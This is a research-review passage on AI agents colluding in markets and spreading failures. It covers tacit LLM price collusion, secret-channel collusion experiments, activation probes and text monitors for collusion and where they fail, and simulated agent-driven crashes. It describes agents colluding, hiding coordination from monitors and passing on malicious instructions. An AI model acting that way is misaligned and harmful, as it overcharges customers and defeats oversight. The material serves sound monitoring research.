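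Afisha Daily reported that one X user claimed his agent had invented the religion while he slept. Li's evidence doesn't refute this, because an account with irregular timing, like the one that published the founding post on 29 January, can still publish a particular post by itself. The owner's chat history with the agent and the file that sets its personality would be much better evidence, but both are normally on the owner's computer. If Moltbook had verified agents' owners, an investigator would know whom to ask for these records, though the owner could have deleted or edited them by then.

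## Experiments on detecting collusion between agents

On Moltbook, researchers could recognise coordinated accounts by their timing because the accounts posted thousands of messages within minutes. But sellers' agents can keep prices high together without exchanging messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let agents built on language models set prices in simulated markets with few sellers. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude and they could not communicate. Small, harmless-looking changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected the prices.

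Calvano and colleagues reported similar results in 2020 for simpler pricing programs that learned by trial and error. Those programs needed long training, whereas a merchant could start using a language model right away.

Agrawal and colleagues found in 2025 that sellers' agents in simulated auctions colluded more when they could message each other. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) cites 2025 work on AI trading agents as further evidence that agents can collude without being asked to. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) cites 2026 experiments by Syrnikov and colleagues in which a stated ban alone didn't prevent collusion when agents were under pressure to do well.

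### Two merchants and no messages

Suppose two timber merchants, Northfield and Easton, each pay 60 dollars for an oak board, and together they sell 100 boards a week. To keep the arithmetic simple, their agents can charge only 80 or 90 dollars. Customers buy from the cheaper merchant, or split evenly if the prices are equal. The weekly profits are:

| | Easton charges 80 | Easton charges 90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
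| Northfield charges 80 | 1,000 dollars each | Northfield 2,000, Easton 0 |
| Northfield charges 90 | Northfield 0, Easton 2,000 | 1,500 dollars each |

In any single week, an agent earns more by charging 80, whatever the other does. But these agents compete every week. Suppose both have settled into the habit of charging 90, but if either price drops to 80, both charge 80 for the next four weeks before returning to 90. If Northfield undercuts Easton, it earns 2,000 dollars once and then 1,000 a week for four weeks, for a total of 6,000, compared with 7,500 if it had stayed at 90. Neither agent has a reason to undercut, and customers pay an extra 1,000 dollars a week.

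Nobody could find this tacit collusion by reading messages, because the agents don't write to each other and each truthfully tells the joinery that its oak costs 90 dollars. Even their private notes might contain only a remark that a price cut could start a price war, which an honest competitor might also write. Fish and colleagues found that worries about price wars contributed to the high prices.

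Price records are more useful. Suppose Northfield cuts its price in week 2 to clear some stock:

| Week | Cost of a board | Northfield's price | Easton's price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| 3 to 6 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| 7 | 60 | 90 | 90 |

Week 7 is suspicious because both merchants raise their prices at once, although their costs haven't changed. If they were competing, neither would want to raise its price first, because it would lose all its customers. If a poor harvest had raised the cost of a board to 70 dollars, a price of 90 would leave the same margin as 80 did before. In 2003, Bajari and Ye proposed a related test for auctions that checks whether bids still move together after accounting for costs.

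An investigator therefore needs every seller's prices and costs over a long period. A marketplace has the prices but usually not the costs, while a competition authority may be able to demand both. Even with both, a single episode is weak evidence of collusion, since demand for oak might have risen in week 7. The same pattern after ten price cuts would be much harder to explain without collusion.

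Detecting collusion is easier in a simulation, where researchers can force one agent to cut its price and see how the other reacts. An authority could run the same test if it obtained a working copy of a merchant's agent.

### Colosseum: who loses when two agents talk in private

When agents do exchange messages, a monitor has more evidence, but it still has to tell collusion from ordinary teamwork. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares what agents say with what they do. In its simulations, a team of agents discusses plans and then acts on a shared goal, such as dividing up software tasks, scheduling meetings or moving patients through hospitals.

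Because the researchers express the goal as a formula, they can calculate the team's best possible score. Regret is that score minus the team's actual score. If the best possible score is 100 and the team gets 85, its regret is 15.

A team can also score badly because its agents play poorly, so Nakamura and colleagues check which agents bear the loss. For each agent, they calculate how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. They then subtract the average for members of the suspected coalition from the average for outsiders. For example, if four outsiders each missed out on 4 points and two members each missed out on 1, the coalition's advantage is 3.

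To test whether agents collude without being told to, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel and said nothing about using it against the others. They compared the results with runs of the same tasks without the channel. In a separate condition, they told the pair to maximise its own joint reward. Another language model rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Change compared with no private channel | Not told to collude | Told to favour the pair |
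| --- | --- | --- |
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude in their abstract that most models tend to collude when given a secret channel, but their statistics don't support this for the agents' actions. If the channel had no effect, about half of the 19 models would still show some increase by chance. The average increase was 0.31, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true average could easily be zero. One model, GPT-4.1-mini, showed a significant increase over 50 runs, but the researchers chose it for the longer test because it had already shown a large increase.

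The messages changed more reliably, with their average rating rising by 0.51 points (interval 0.35 to 0.71). But this is a small change on a scale where 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one message that the paper presents as unprompted collusion, an agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work, which looks like good teamwork. The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to communicate, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy.

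Agents told to collude sometimes planned it in their messages but then made ordinary choices, a pattern the researchers call "collusion on paper". A monitor that reads only messages would flag these cases even though nobody lost anything.

Reading the private channel can be effective against collusion. In 40 pairs of runs with agents told to collude, a language model audited the channel and reported suspicious conversations to the whole team. The coalition's advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4. However, the auditor was told to flag any private agreement about who would do which task, whether or not it affected anyone else. The experiment doesn't show how many honest pairs of agents it would have reported.

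The regret measure requires a goal that all the agents are supposed to share, and researchers must know which agents belong to the coalition. The joinery and its timber merchants have no common goal, since the joinery wants to buy oak cheaply and the merchants want to sell it at a high price. Colosseum is therefore better suited to testing a company's own team of agents before they start work than to policing a market.

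### How an activation probe works

Text monitors miss some collusion because the messages they can read may contain no sign of it. An activation probe is a detector that instead uses activations, the long lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes text. To build a probe, researchers record activations from agents known to be colluding and agents known to be honest, then train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart.

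The classifier learns a weight for each activation and scores an agent by the weighted sum of its activations. For example, if an agent had only two activations, 1 and 2, and their weights were 0.6 and 0.8, its score would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Real models have thousands of activations.

The monitor then has to combine the agents' scores into one group score. Suppose four agents score 2.2, 1.8, 0.3 and 0.1. One method takes the highest score, 2.2. Another subtracts the average of the lower two from the average of the upper two, which gives 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. The second method works well if exactly two of the four are colluding, but a real monitor wouldn't know how many are.

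Rose and colleagues test five such methods on NARCBench, a set of scenarios they first published in April 2026. It has three parts:

| Part | Task | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core | Four agents debate a decision and vote, for example on a medical or financial case | 100 |
| Transfer | Six other kinds of task, such as reviewing code, framing news and trading stocks | 72 |
| Stego | A card game in which two of the four players may secretly share information | 40 |

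In half the runs, some agents receive secret instructions to collude and a private channel for making plans. The monitor gets either the public messages or the activations recorded as the agents wrote them, but can't read the secret instructions or the private channel. The researchers train the probes only on Core, so the other two parts show how well the probes work on unfamiliar scenarios.

### Detection rates on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

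The usual measure of performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two collusive runs score 5 and 3, and two honest runs score 4 and 1. The collusive run scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

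On Core, probes reached an AUROC of 1.00 for all four models that Rose and colleagues tested, even in subject areas left out of the training. In the card game, the best method for each model reached at least 0.99. Claude Sonnet, which read only the transcripts, caught 11 of the 20 collusive games even after seeing examples of collusion from Core. But the best method varied from model to model, and the researchers could identify it only after seeing the results, whereas a company would have to choose a method in advance.

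The probes did much worse on Transfer. For one model, Llama 3.1 70B, the best method caught only 38 per cent of the collusive runs when the researchers limited false alarms to 1 per cent. The true false-alarm rate could be higher than that limit, because Transfer has only 36 honest runs. A single false alarm would be a rate of 2.8 per cent, so the threshold has to be high enough to produce none. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 8 per cent would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of producing no alarms in 36 honest runs.

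Rose and colleagues also tried the probes on agents that nobody had told to collude. Pairs of agents had to check each other's work, but a software bug kept them from sending enough of it for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the other's work anyway. Three of the five methods were no better than chance, and the best reached 0.728. Agents stated any reasoning about colluding in only two of the 229 cases. The researchers acknowledge that some of these agents may have shown poor judgement rather than colluded.

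### Do colluders share concealed thoughts?

Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, use a tool that converts a model's activations at a given point in the text into a list of words the model is disposed to say, whether or not it says them. They applied the tool to 100 colluding agents in Core, all running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, just before each agent replied. They then gave the same agents honest instructions and repeated the test.

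| Words in the agent's internal state | Colluders | Same agents with honest instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresentation, concealment or remorse | 86% | 33% |
| Remorse | 51% | 3% |
| Concealment | 14% | 1% |

The 86 per cent figure is less striking than it looks. The researchers built their word lists from words unusually common in the colluders' internal states, which probably inflates the difference. The list for misrepresentation also includes "wrong", "bias" and "unfair", which could easily appear in the internal states of an honest agent discussing a biased hiring system. The list for remorse includes "apologize" and "regret", and models often begin a refusal with an apology, so some of these agents may have been close to refusing.

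A separate experiment gives stronger evidence that the internal words matter. In the card game, one player secretly tells another whether the running card count is negative, neutral or "hot". When Molinari and Bettineschi swapped "hot" and "negative" in the second player's internal state, that player misread 57 per cent of the negative counts as hot, compared with 2 per cent before the swap. Swapping random pairs of words had no such effect.

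The researchers also built a detector that needs no examples of collusion. It looks for two agents that share more internal concepts with each other than with the rest of the group. Its average AUROC over four models is below, next to that of NARCBench's probes:

| Detector | Core | Card game | Transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared concepts | 0.921 | 0.991 | 0.519 |
| NARCBench probes | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.729 |

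On Transfer, the new detector did barely better than guessing. It assumes that honest agents all have the same role, so that only colluding agents would share concepts the others lack. But in Transfer, one agent may be a developer and the other three reviewers, and honest reviewers naturally share concepts that the developer lacks. The detector also had only one message from each agent. On Core, its AUROC rose from 0.78 after one round of discussion to 0.92 after three.

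This is a serious problem for agent economies, where buyers, merchants and hauliers have different roles. The detector also requires all the agents to run on the same model. In a group of four, it can only divide the agents into two pairs, so an investigator would still have to work out which pair, if either, is colluding.

### Told to collude, or decided to?

In NARCBench, every colluding agent was instructed to collude, and no honest agent was. A probe has no direct access to this instruction, but the instruction affects the agent's activations. The probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the instruction's effect, even if it revealed nothing about what the agent intended to do.

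Mohsin and Rahman test this with 2,500 committee discussions based on NARCBench's Core scenarios. They add honest groups that resemble colluding ones. Some honest agents receive the same instruction to collude but refuse, some use a private channel honestly, and others openly say which option they prefer. The published NARCBench method could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46).

Another published detector, AcMAS, raises an alarm when an agent's internal state differs from that of normal agents. Its code isn't public, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt it from the description and got these results:

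| Agents | Share flagged |
| --- | --- |
| Colluders | 88% |
| Agents that refused to collude | 85% |
| Agents that coordinated honestly in private | 76% |
| Ordinary honest agents | 19% |

Even a simple classifier based on message length, speaking order, number of messages and group size distinguished colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.883. A probe's high score on this standard comparison is therefore weak evidence that it has detected anything specific to collusion.

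Mohsin and Rahman then trained a new probe with the look-alikes among its honest examples. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but the AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers deleted the instruction and the private conversation and ran the same replies through the model again. Deleting the text also gave the probe unfamiliar input, which may explain part of the drop. With two other models and a code-review task, the AUROC fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80. Most of the signal seems to come from the instruction.

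A probe that responds to instructions could still warn a company that someone has secretly told its agents to collude, even if the agents refused. But a company that can read its agents' instructions doesn't need a probe for this, and the probe would probably miss agents like those of Fish and colleagues, which raised prices without any instruction to collude.

To isolate the decision to collude, the researchers gave agents identical instructions that let them choose whether to join. They trained a probe to separate the agents that joined from those that refused, then tested it on the colluders and refusers from the main experiment with the instruction removed, where it had an AUROC of 0.73. In another test, they trained the collusive goal into the model so that no instruction mentioned it, and probes identified these agents with an AUROC of 0.995. Activations seem to contain some information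 about an agent's goal or decision, but in the second test the probes may have detected other traces of the training.

### Attempts, successes and the moment of the alarm

A test can also make detection look easier by counting only successful collusion. In the committee task, collusion succeeds if every colluder votes for the option they secretly agreed on. After the vote, a rule that flags any group with a vote for that option has an AUROC of 0.990 without using a probe or language model. The rule detects nothing before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman point out that Core in NARCBench also scores groups after the vote.

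Only 412 of the 1,000 collusion attempts succeeded. Scoring a monitor on those alone ignores whether it caught the other 588, which a company would also want to know about. The company would also want the alarm before it makes its decision. If a joinery learns on Friday that two merchants' agents rigged its Wednesday auction for oak, it may already have paid for the wood.

Mohsin and Rahman therefore count every attempt and score it before the vote. With false alarms limited to 1 per cent, the results are:

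| Monitor | Attempts caught |
| --- | --- |
| Published NARCBench method | 6% |
| Language models reading the discussion | 10% and 25% |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices | 45% |
| Probe trained with look-alikes | 86% |

The text monitors had little evidence to use, because in 57 per cent of attempts no colluder publicly argued for the agreed option before the vote. Even a monitor that knew every agent's public position in every round caught only 5 per cent of attempts. A more capable monitor reading the same discussions might not do much better. The 86 per cent figure comes from the probe that relies mostly on the instruction, so it is weak evidence about collusion that arises without an instruction.

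### A thousand false alarms

Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent can overwhelm investigators if collusion is rare. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 groups of agents in a marketplace collude. The best probe in the last table would catch 86 of them, but it would also flag 1 per cent of the 99,900 honest groups, or 999. Only 86 of the 1,085 alarms would be real, about one in thirteen.

In general, if *c* is the share of groups that collude, *r* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

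*cr* / (*cr* + (1 − *c*)*f*).

For the same marketplace, this gives:

| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Colluding groups caught | Honest groups flagged | Alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published NARCBench method | 1% | 6 | 999 | 0.6% |
| Probe trained on free choices | 1% | 45 | 999 | 4% |
| Probe trained with look-alikes | 1% | 86 | 999 | 8% |
| The same probe with a stricter threshold | 0.1% | 70 | 100 | 41% |

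The stricter threshold looks like a good trade-off, since it removes nine-tenths of the false alarms and misses only 16 more colluding groups. But its 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate isn't very precise, because it is based on about four false alarms among 3,894 honest discussions. If only one group in 10,000 colluded, even this threshold would flag 100 honest groups for every seven colluding ones.

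Actual false-alarm rates could be higher, because the honest groups in a market may not resemble those in the experiment. Mohsin and Rahman report that their limit on false alarms failed when they only reworded the agents' instructions, although they found a way to restore it.

Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. If the marketplace checked an honest group every day with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and the daily errors were independent, it would have a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of flagging the group at least once in 30 days. Rose and colleagues describe a method for limiting the overall chance of a false alarm. The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after each check by a number that averages no more than 1 for honest groups. It raises an alarm if the score reaches 100. For instance, checks that give 4, 5 and 6 bring the score to 120. An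 honest group has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100, however long the monitoring lasts. The researchers haven't yet tested the method on a large scale.

An alarm should therefore lead to a review of the group's activity logs and prices rather than an automatic ban. If the marketplace suspended every group that the 86 per cent probe flagged, it would suspend about twelve honest groups for each colluding one.

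### Who could run these monitors

Only whoever runs a model can access its activations. If the joinery's agent uses a model over the internet, only the company hosting the model could run a probe. If the joinery downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines, it can install a probe itself. A marketplace usually can't see the internal states of the agents that trade through it.

Probes are most practical when one company runs all the agents in a group, as OpenAI did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. They are much harder to use on a cartel of three timber merchants whose agents run on three companies' models. Each company could keep its agent's activations private by sending the marketplace only a score calculated from them. But the companies would first have to put their scores on a common scale, and the shared-concepts detector wouldn't work at all across different models.

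Agent IDs would partly help with this, because the marketplace has to know which scores belong to the same group. Mohsin and Rahman cite experiments by Makins and colleagues in which monitors that checked one agent at a time missed attacks spread over several agents, unless the defender knew which agents belonged together. A delegation chain could provide this information for a purchasing agent and its sub-agents. It wouldn't link agents that belong to different merchants, so the marketplace would have to infer those groups from the agents' contacts or prices.

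The merchants also have little reason to cooperate. If tacit collusion brings Northfield an extra $500 a week, it gains nothing by installing a probe that might reveal this. A merchant that runs its own model could leave the probe out or withhold the results, and nobody else could check. A company that hosts models for many merchants could monitor them more easily, but it might lose customers if it reported them. Unless a law or a marketplace's rules required such reports, investigators would probably have to rely on price records, which they can collect without access to anyone's model.

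## Cascading failures: from the 2010 flash crash to simulated agent markets

Agents can also cause harm together without colluding. In a cascade, a failure spreads from agent to agent through their dependencies or their reactions to each other, even though each agent may be doing what its owner wanted. Financial markets had this problem with much simpler programs, long before anyone used language models to trade.

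### The crash of 6 May 2010

That afternoon, a US fund manager set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, to protect itself against falling prices. Its program kept sales at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price. On a calm day this is a sensible rule, because high volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers. On 6 May it contributed to a crash:

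1. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much for long, bought many of the first contracts.
2. They soon held more than they wanted and began selling, often to each other. In one period of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.
3. All this trading raised the volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster.
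4. The fall spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs stopped trading, since such a sudden drop might have meant that their data were wrong. With few buyers left, some shares sold for a cent.

A five-second pause in trading on the futures exchange ended the fall there, and most shares recovered within half an hour. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) puts the temporary loss at nearly a trillion dollars and the fall at about 9 per cent.

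The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published their staff's account on 30 September, nearly five months after the crash. They had to combine records from many exchanges and brokers, and most of these records didn't show which customer had placed an order. Prosecutors didn't charge Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, until 2015. They accused him of placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.

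### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC proposed a remedy, the Consolidated Audit Trail, within weeks of the crash and adopted it in 2012. It requires brokers and exchanges to report every order for US shares and options, including each change, cancellation and trade. Each customer has the same number at every broker, so an investigator can follow one trader across the whole market. This is probably the closest existing equivalent to an agent economy in which every transaction carries an ID.

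The SEC approved the detailed plan for the consolidated audit trail in 2016, the exchanges replaced their first contractor in 2019, and brokers began reporting in June 2020, ten years after the crash. In 2016 the SEC expected the central database to cost roughly 50 million dollars a year to run, but by 2025 the annual budget was about 250 million. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding plan, which had allowed the exchanges to pass the whole bill on to brokers.

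The privacy dispute was just as persistent. Critics objected that the Trail recorded the trades of millions of people who weren't suspected of anything, and that a hacker could learn who owned what. In 2020 the SEC removed Social Security numbers and account numbers from the design. Investors sued in 2024, arguing that the collection was an unconstitutional search. In February 2025 the SEC also exempted brokers from reporting the names, addresses and birth years of individual US customers. An investigator can still follow a customer number, but has to ask the broker whose it is. The broker's role resembles that of the trusted intermediary Chan and his co-authors suggested for agent IDs, and the Trail keeps most of its value for reconstructing a crash. In late 2025 the Trail was still running while the SEC reviewed its cost and scope.

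The Consolidated Audit Trail would be of limited use in a crash caused by AI agents. Brokers have until the next morning to report, so it can help explain a crash but not stop one. It doesn't cover futures, where the 2010 crash began. Its customer numbers identify the account holder rather than the agent or model that chose the trade, so a thousand customers whose agents all run on one model would look like a thousand independent investors.

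### Four hundred agents in a simulated market

Wang and Saxena, of Texas A&M University, tested what such investors might do to a market. They first gave three language models 108 descriptions of a market, three times each. Each description included a share's recent prices, the agent's holding of 300 shares and its profit or loss so far. Half also included an unsourced headline about a fraud investigation. The model had to answer with one order to buy, sell or hold.

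Without the headline, the models behaved very differently. GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. Gemini 3.5 Flash often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares. DeepSeek V4 Flash tended to sell after a sharp fall if it was already losing money, and did so in 89 per cent of cases when the price had dropped by 6 per cent in five minutes. Selling in response to a fall would push the price down further.

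The researchers then simulated an hour of trading in one stock with a true value of $100. Ordinary investors buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above, and they buy more the further it falls. Each AI agent manages 300 shares and decides once every four minutes, with the same probabilities as the model it represents. After ten minutes, an outside trader sells 220,000 shares over five minutes. Without AI agents, the price falls by 9.2 per cent and soon recovers, much as in 2010.

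With 400 DeepSeek agents, the same sale lowers the price by 17.3 per cent. The outside seller pushes the price down, which leaves some agents losing money. Those agents sell everything, the price drops again, and more agents sell. This happens without anyone attacking or hijacking anything. The agents' owners bear much of the cost, ending up on average 6.9 per cent worse off than if they had kept their shares.

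Wang and Saxena also varied the conditions:

| Agents in the outside sale | Deepest fall |
| --- | --- |
| None | 9.2% |
| 200 DeepSeek agents | 13.8% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents | 17.3% |
| 400, deciding every minute | 35.9% |
| 400, each on its own cycle of 1 to 10 minutes | 13.3% |
| 400, divided among the three models | 12.8% |
| 400, each selling in four smaller orders | 11.2% |
| 800 DeepSeek agents | 23.7% |

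Faster agents make the crash much worse because they sell again before ordinary investors have absorbed the previous sales. Agents that spread out their orders do less damage.

The fake headline shows even more clearly that timing matters. Four hundred agents hold 120,000 shares. The price falls by 2.6 per cent when an outside seller sells that many over ten minutes, but by about 9.6 per cent when the headline prompts the agents to sell theirs within four minutes. This happens with all three models, including Luna, which sold in 77 per cent of the headline cases.

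The exact figures shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The simulation bases DeepSeek's behaviour in each market state on only nine answers, though resampling them still gave falls of about 16 to 18 per cent. The simulated share is also thinly traded, and a deeper market takes more agents to crash. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough for the headline to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1 per cent of the accounts that the broker Robinhood had reported opening for AI agents, but all 1,500 would have to hold the same share and decide like the same model. The simulation is still convincing evidence that a model's reaction to falling prices can be harmless in one account but dangerous when hundreds of accounts share it.

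Every agent here would pass an identity check, and a monitor watching a single account would see one ordinary sale. Only someone who can see many accounts at once, such as a large broker or the exchange, could notice the problem.

### Errors that pass unnoticed

People notice a market crash quickly because everyone can see the price. When agents exchange statements rather than orders, an error may have no visible effect for days. Reid and colleagues note that language models invent answers and often misstate how confident they are. Programmers usually find an agent's mistakes quickly because they can test the code. In legal work, only a qualified person can check the result. In long-term planning, there may be nothing to check it against, so early errors compound at every later step.

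Suppose the joinery's purchasing agent misreads a supplier's page and records the oak's moisture content as 8 per cent instead of 18. A planning agent reads the record and schedules the boards for immediate use. A sales agent reads the schedule and promises a customer a table by May. The error now affects three records, two of which contain no moisture figure, even though the planning and sales agents correctly used what they received. The invented contact list in the AI Village spread in a similar way.

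In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe a more dangerous hypothetical case. An attacker alters a document that an electricity grid's AI assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching operation. A tired operator accepts the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure. Other tools then reuse the same false information, which further strains neighbouring systems and complicates the recovery. The researchers point out that shared models and data can connect systems that appear separate on a map of the physical network.

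### When an error keeps growing

Whether such an error dies out depends mainly on how many agents receive it and how often they accept it. Wang and Saxena use a branching model, which biologists also use for epidemics. If each faulty output reaches *k* agents and each of them accepts it and passes it on with probability *p*, the average number of new failures is

*R* = *kp*.

Suppose each faulty output reaches five agents and each accepts it with probability 0.15. Then *R* is 0.75. The first failure causes 0.75 new ones on average, these cause 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56, and so on. The expected total, including the first, is

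1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4.

If the probability of acceptance rises to 0.25, *R* is 1.25 and the sum grows without limit. On average, the tenth round adds about nine new failures and the twentieth about 87. The error still has about a 55 per cent chance of dying out by luck, for example if all five of the first recipients reject it. Otherwise, it keeps growing until it runs out of agents.

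Several measures could bring *R* back down from 1.25 to 0.75:

| Measure | Calculation | *R* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send each output to three agents instead of five | 3 × 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Have recipients check claims, so that they accept fewer false ones | 5 × 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Catch 40% of faulty agents before they send anything | 5 × 0.25 × 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Only give every agent an ID | 5 × 0.25 | 1.25 |

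IDs can help indirectly. If the joinery discovers on Wednesday that the moisture figure is wrong, it can use a log that links messages to agents to find out which agents received and used the figure, then correct the schedule and the promise to the customer. This only works if someone notices the original error and the log records which information each agent relied on.

Wang and Saxena apply the model to malicious instructions that agents pass to each other. In one published test, such instructions succeeded 10.7 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model tested. At that rate, *R* exceeds 1 when ten agents read each message, and with twenty readers one compromised agent has an 85 per cent chance of starting a lasting outbreak. These figures probably overstate the danger, because an agent that follows a malicious instruction doesn't necessarily pass it on, as the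 researchers acknowledge. The calculation is still useful to anyone designing a shared message board, because it shows that doubling the number of readers cancels out the benefit of a better model that halves the success rate.

The branching model assumes that the supply of new agents never runs out, whereas Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study a network of fixed size. The two economists work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They draw a dependency graph, in which a line joins two agents if a fault can pass between them, perhaps through a shared tool or password. They keep each line with the probability that a fault passes along it, a method called percolation.

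The result depends on *β*, the average number of lines per agent multiplied by the probability of passing. If *β* is below 1, an outbreak reaches only a handful of agents, however large the network is. Above 1, it can reach a share *S* of the whole network, where

*S* = 1 − e^(−*βS*).

At a *β* of 1.25 this gives about 37 per cent of all agents, and at 2 about 80 per cent. Dividing the network into four unconnected sections would reduce the 80 per cent to 20 if the fault starts in only one section. An attacker who started it in all four would undo the benefit.

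Nagaraj and Lee warn that a company could easily underestimate *β*. It may have separated its agents' passwords and tools so that *β* is a safe 0.8. But if the agents can also message each other, a compromised agent can persuade others to act using their own valid permissions. If this second route adds 0.4, the total is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31 per cent of the agents. The sum assumes that a persuaded agent spreads the fault through both routes, which would often be true if agents share files. To contain an outbreak, a company would therefore have to limit which agents can message each other as well as which agents share passwords.

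### Many agents on one model

Both models treat each agent's response as independent of the others, which is a poor assumption if all the agents run on the same AI model. In the example with an *R* of 0.75, suppose that any error that fools one agent fools all of them. Then 85 per cent of errors do not spread, and 15 per cent spread to every agent they can reach. The first faulty output still causes 0.75 new failures on average, but the expected total of four is badly wrong.

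Nagaraj and Lee use an example to calculate what this means for a large group. Ordinary, independent mistakes cost each agent's owner an average of 150 dollars a month. In 3 per cent of months, a fault in the shared model costs every owner another 1,000 dollars. The average monthly loss is therefore 150 + 0.03 × 1,000 = 180 dollars per agent.

A supervisor cares more about bad months, so Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases. Ordinary mistakes even out across a large group, so the worst five months in a hundred include all three with the shared fault. The average loss in those five is

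150 + (3/5) × 1,000 = 750 dollars per agent.

This figure stays at 750 whether there are a thousand agents or a million. If the agents had no fault in common, it would fall towards 150 as the group grew. Unlike a bank, which can spread its risk by making more small, unrelated loans, a company can't reduce its dependence on a model by running more copies of it.

Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any single model, but different models can make the same mistakes, which a supervisor who only counts suppliers would miss. When Wang and Saxena divided 400 agents among three companies' models, the outside sale did less damage because a third of the agents now ignored price changes. The fake headline still caused a crash in every run because all three models reacted to it the same way. Wang and Saxena also cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both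 got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

Nagaraj and Lee identify another problem that using different models wouldn't solve. Agents may copy what most other agents do. If they did this more when conditions were bad, their losses would rise together even if they shared no model, tool or supplier. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed the crowd less than professional traders had, although they were more inclined to follow it when instructed to maximise profit. Nobody has yet tested whether agents follow the crowd more when conditions are bad.

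### What a supervisor would have to know

All of Nagaraj and Lee's numbers are illustrative. To replace them with estimates for a real market, a supervisor would need records that mostly don't exist yet:

| Quantity | Records needed |
| --- | --- |
| Dependence on a shared model | Each agent's model and version, instructions and tools |
| Damage one agent can do | Its spending limits, and which of its actions nobody can undo |
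| Routes between agents | Shared passwords and tools, and which agents can message each other |
| Chance that a fault passes on | Logs of past incidents, including those that stopped early |
| Capacity to contain a fault | How quickly reviewers and automatic controls respond when busy |

Agent IDs could supply much of the information in the first three rows if they named the model and its version, as Zhou's certificates do, and if a supervisor could read them across companies. The remaining rows are harder to fill because faults that affect a whole market are rare. Nagaraj and Lee note that a supervisor may have seen one or none. Ten years without such a fault would not rule out a risk as high as 20 per cent a year, since the chance of seeing none in that time would still be about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰).

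A supervisor would also struggle to tell why many agents failed at once. A faulty shared model, a fault that spread from one agent to the next, and agents that copied each other can all produce the same totals, and more data of the same kind won't separate these causes. Nagaraj and Lee suggest looking at changes in who can message whom. For example, a marketplace might introduce messaging for half its agents first, so that a supervisor could compare the halves. They also propose making one estimate from the records in the table and another from actual incidents. If the two kept disagreeing, the agents would probably have an unrecorded connection.

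### Can a circuit breaker act in time?

US exchanges introduced an automatic pause for individual shares after 2010. The price may not move more than a set percentage from its average over the previous five minutes, and if it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Wang and Saxena added this pause to their simulation, with a limit of 5 per cent, and compared it with controls on the agents themselves:

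| Control, with 400 DeepSeek agents | Fall after the fake headline | Fall after the outside sale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Agents stop after losing 3% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| All agents' new orders frozen after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause never started after the headline. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell with the price, and the limit fell too. The freeze worked better because it compared the price with its level a minute earlier, and it needed no answer from a language model. The freeze occasionally stopped trading for no good reason, an average of 0.6 times per calm hour with the DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with the Gemini agents, which move the price more when they buy.

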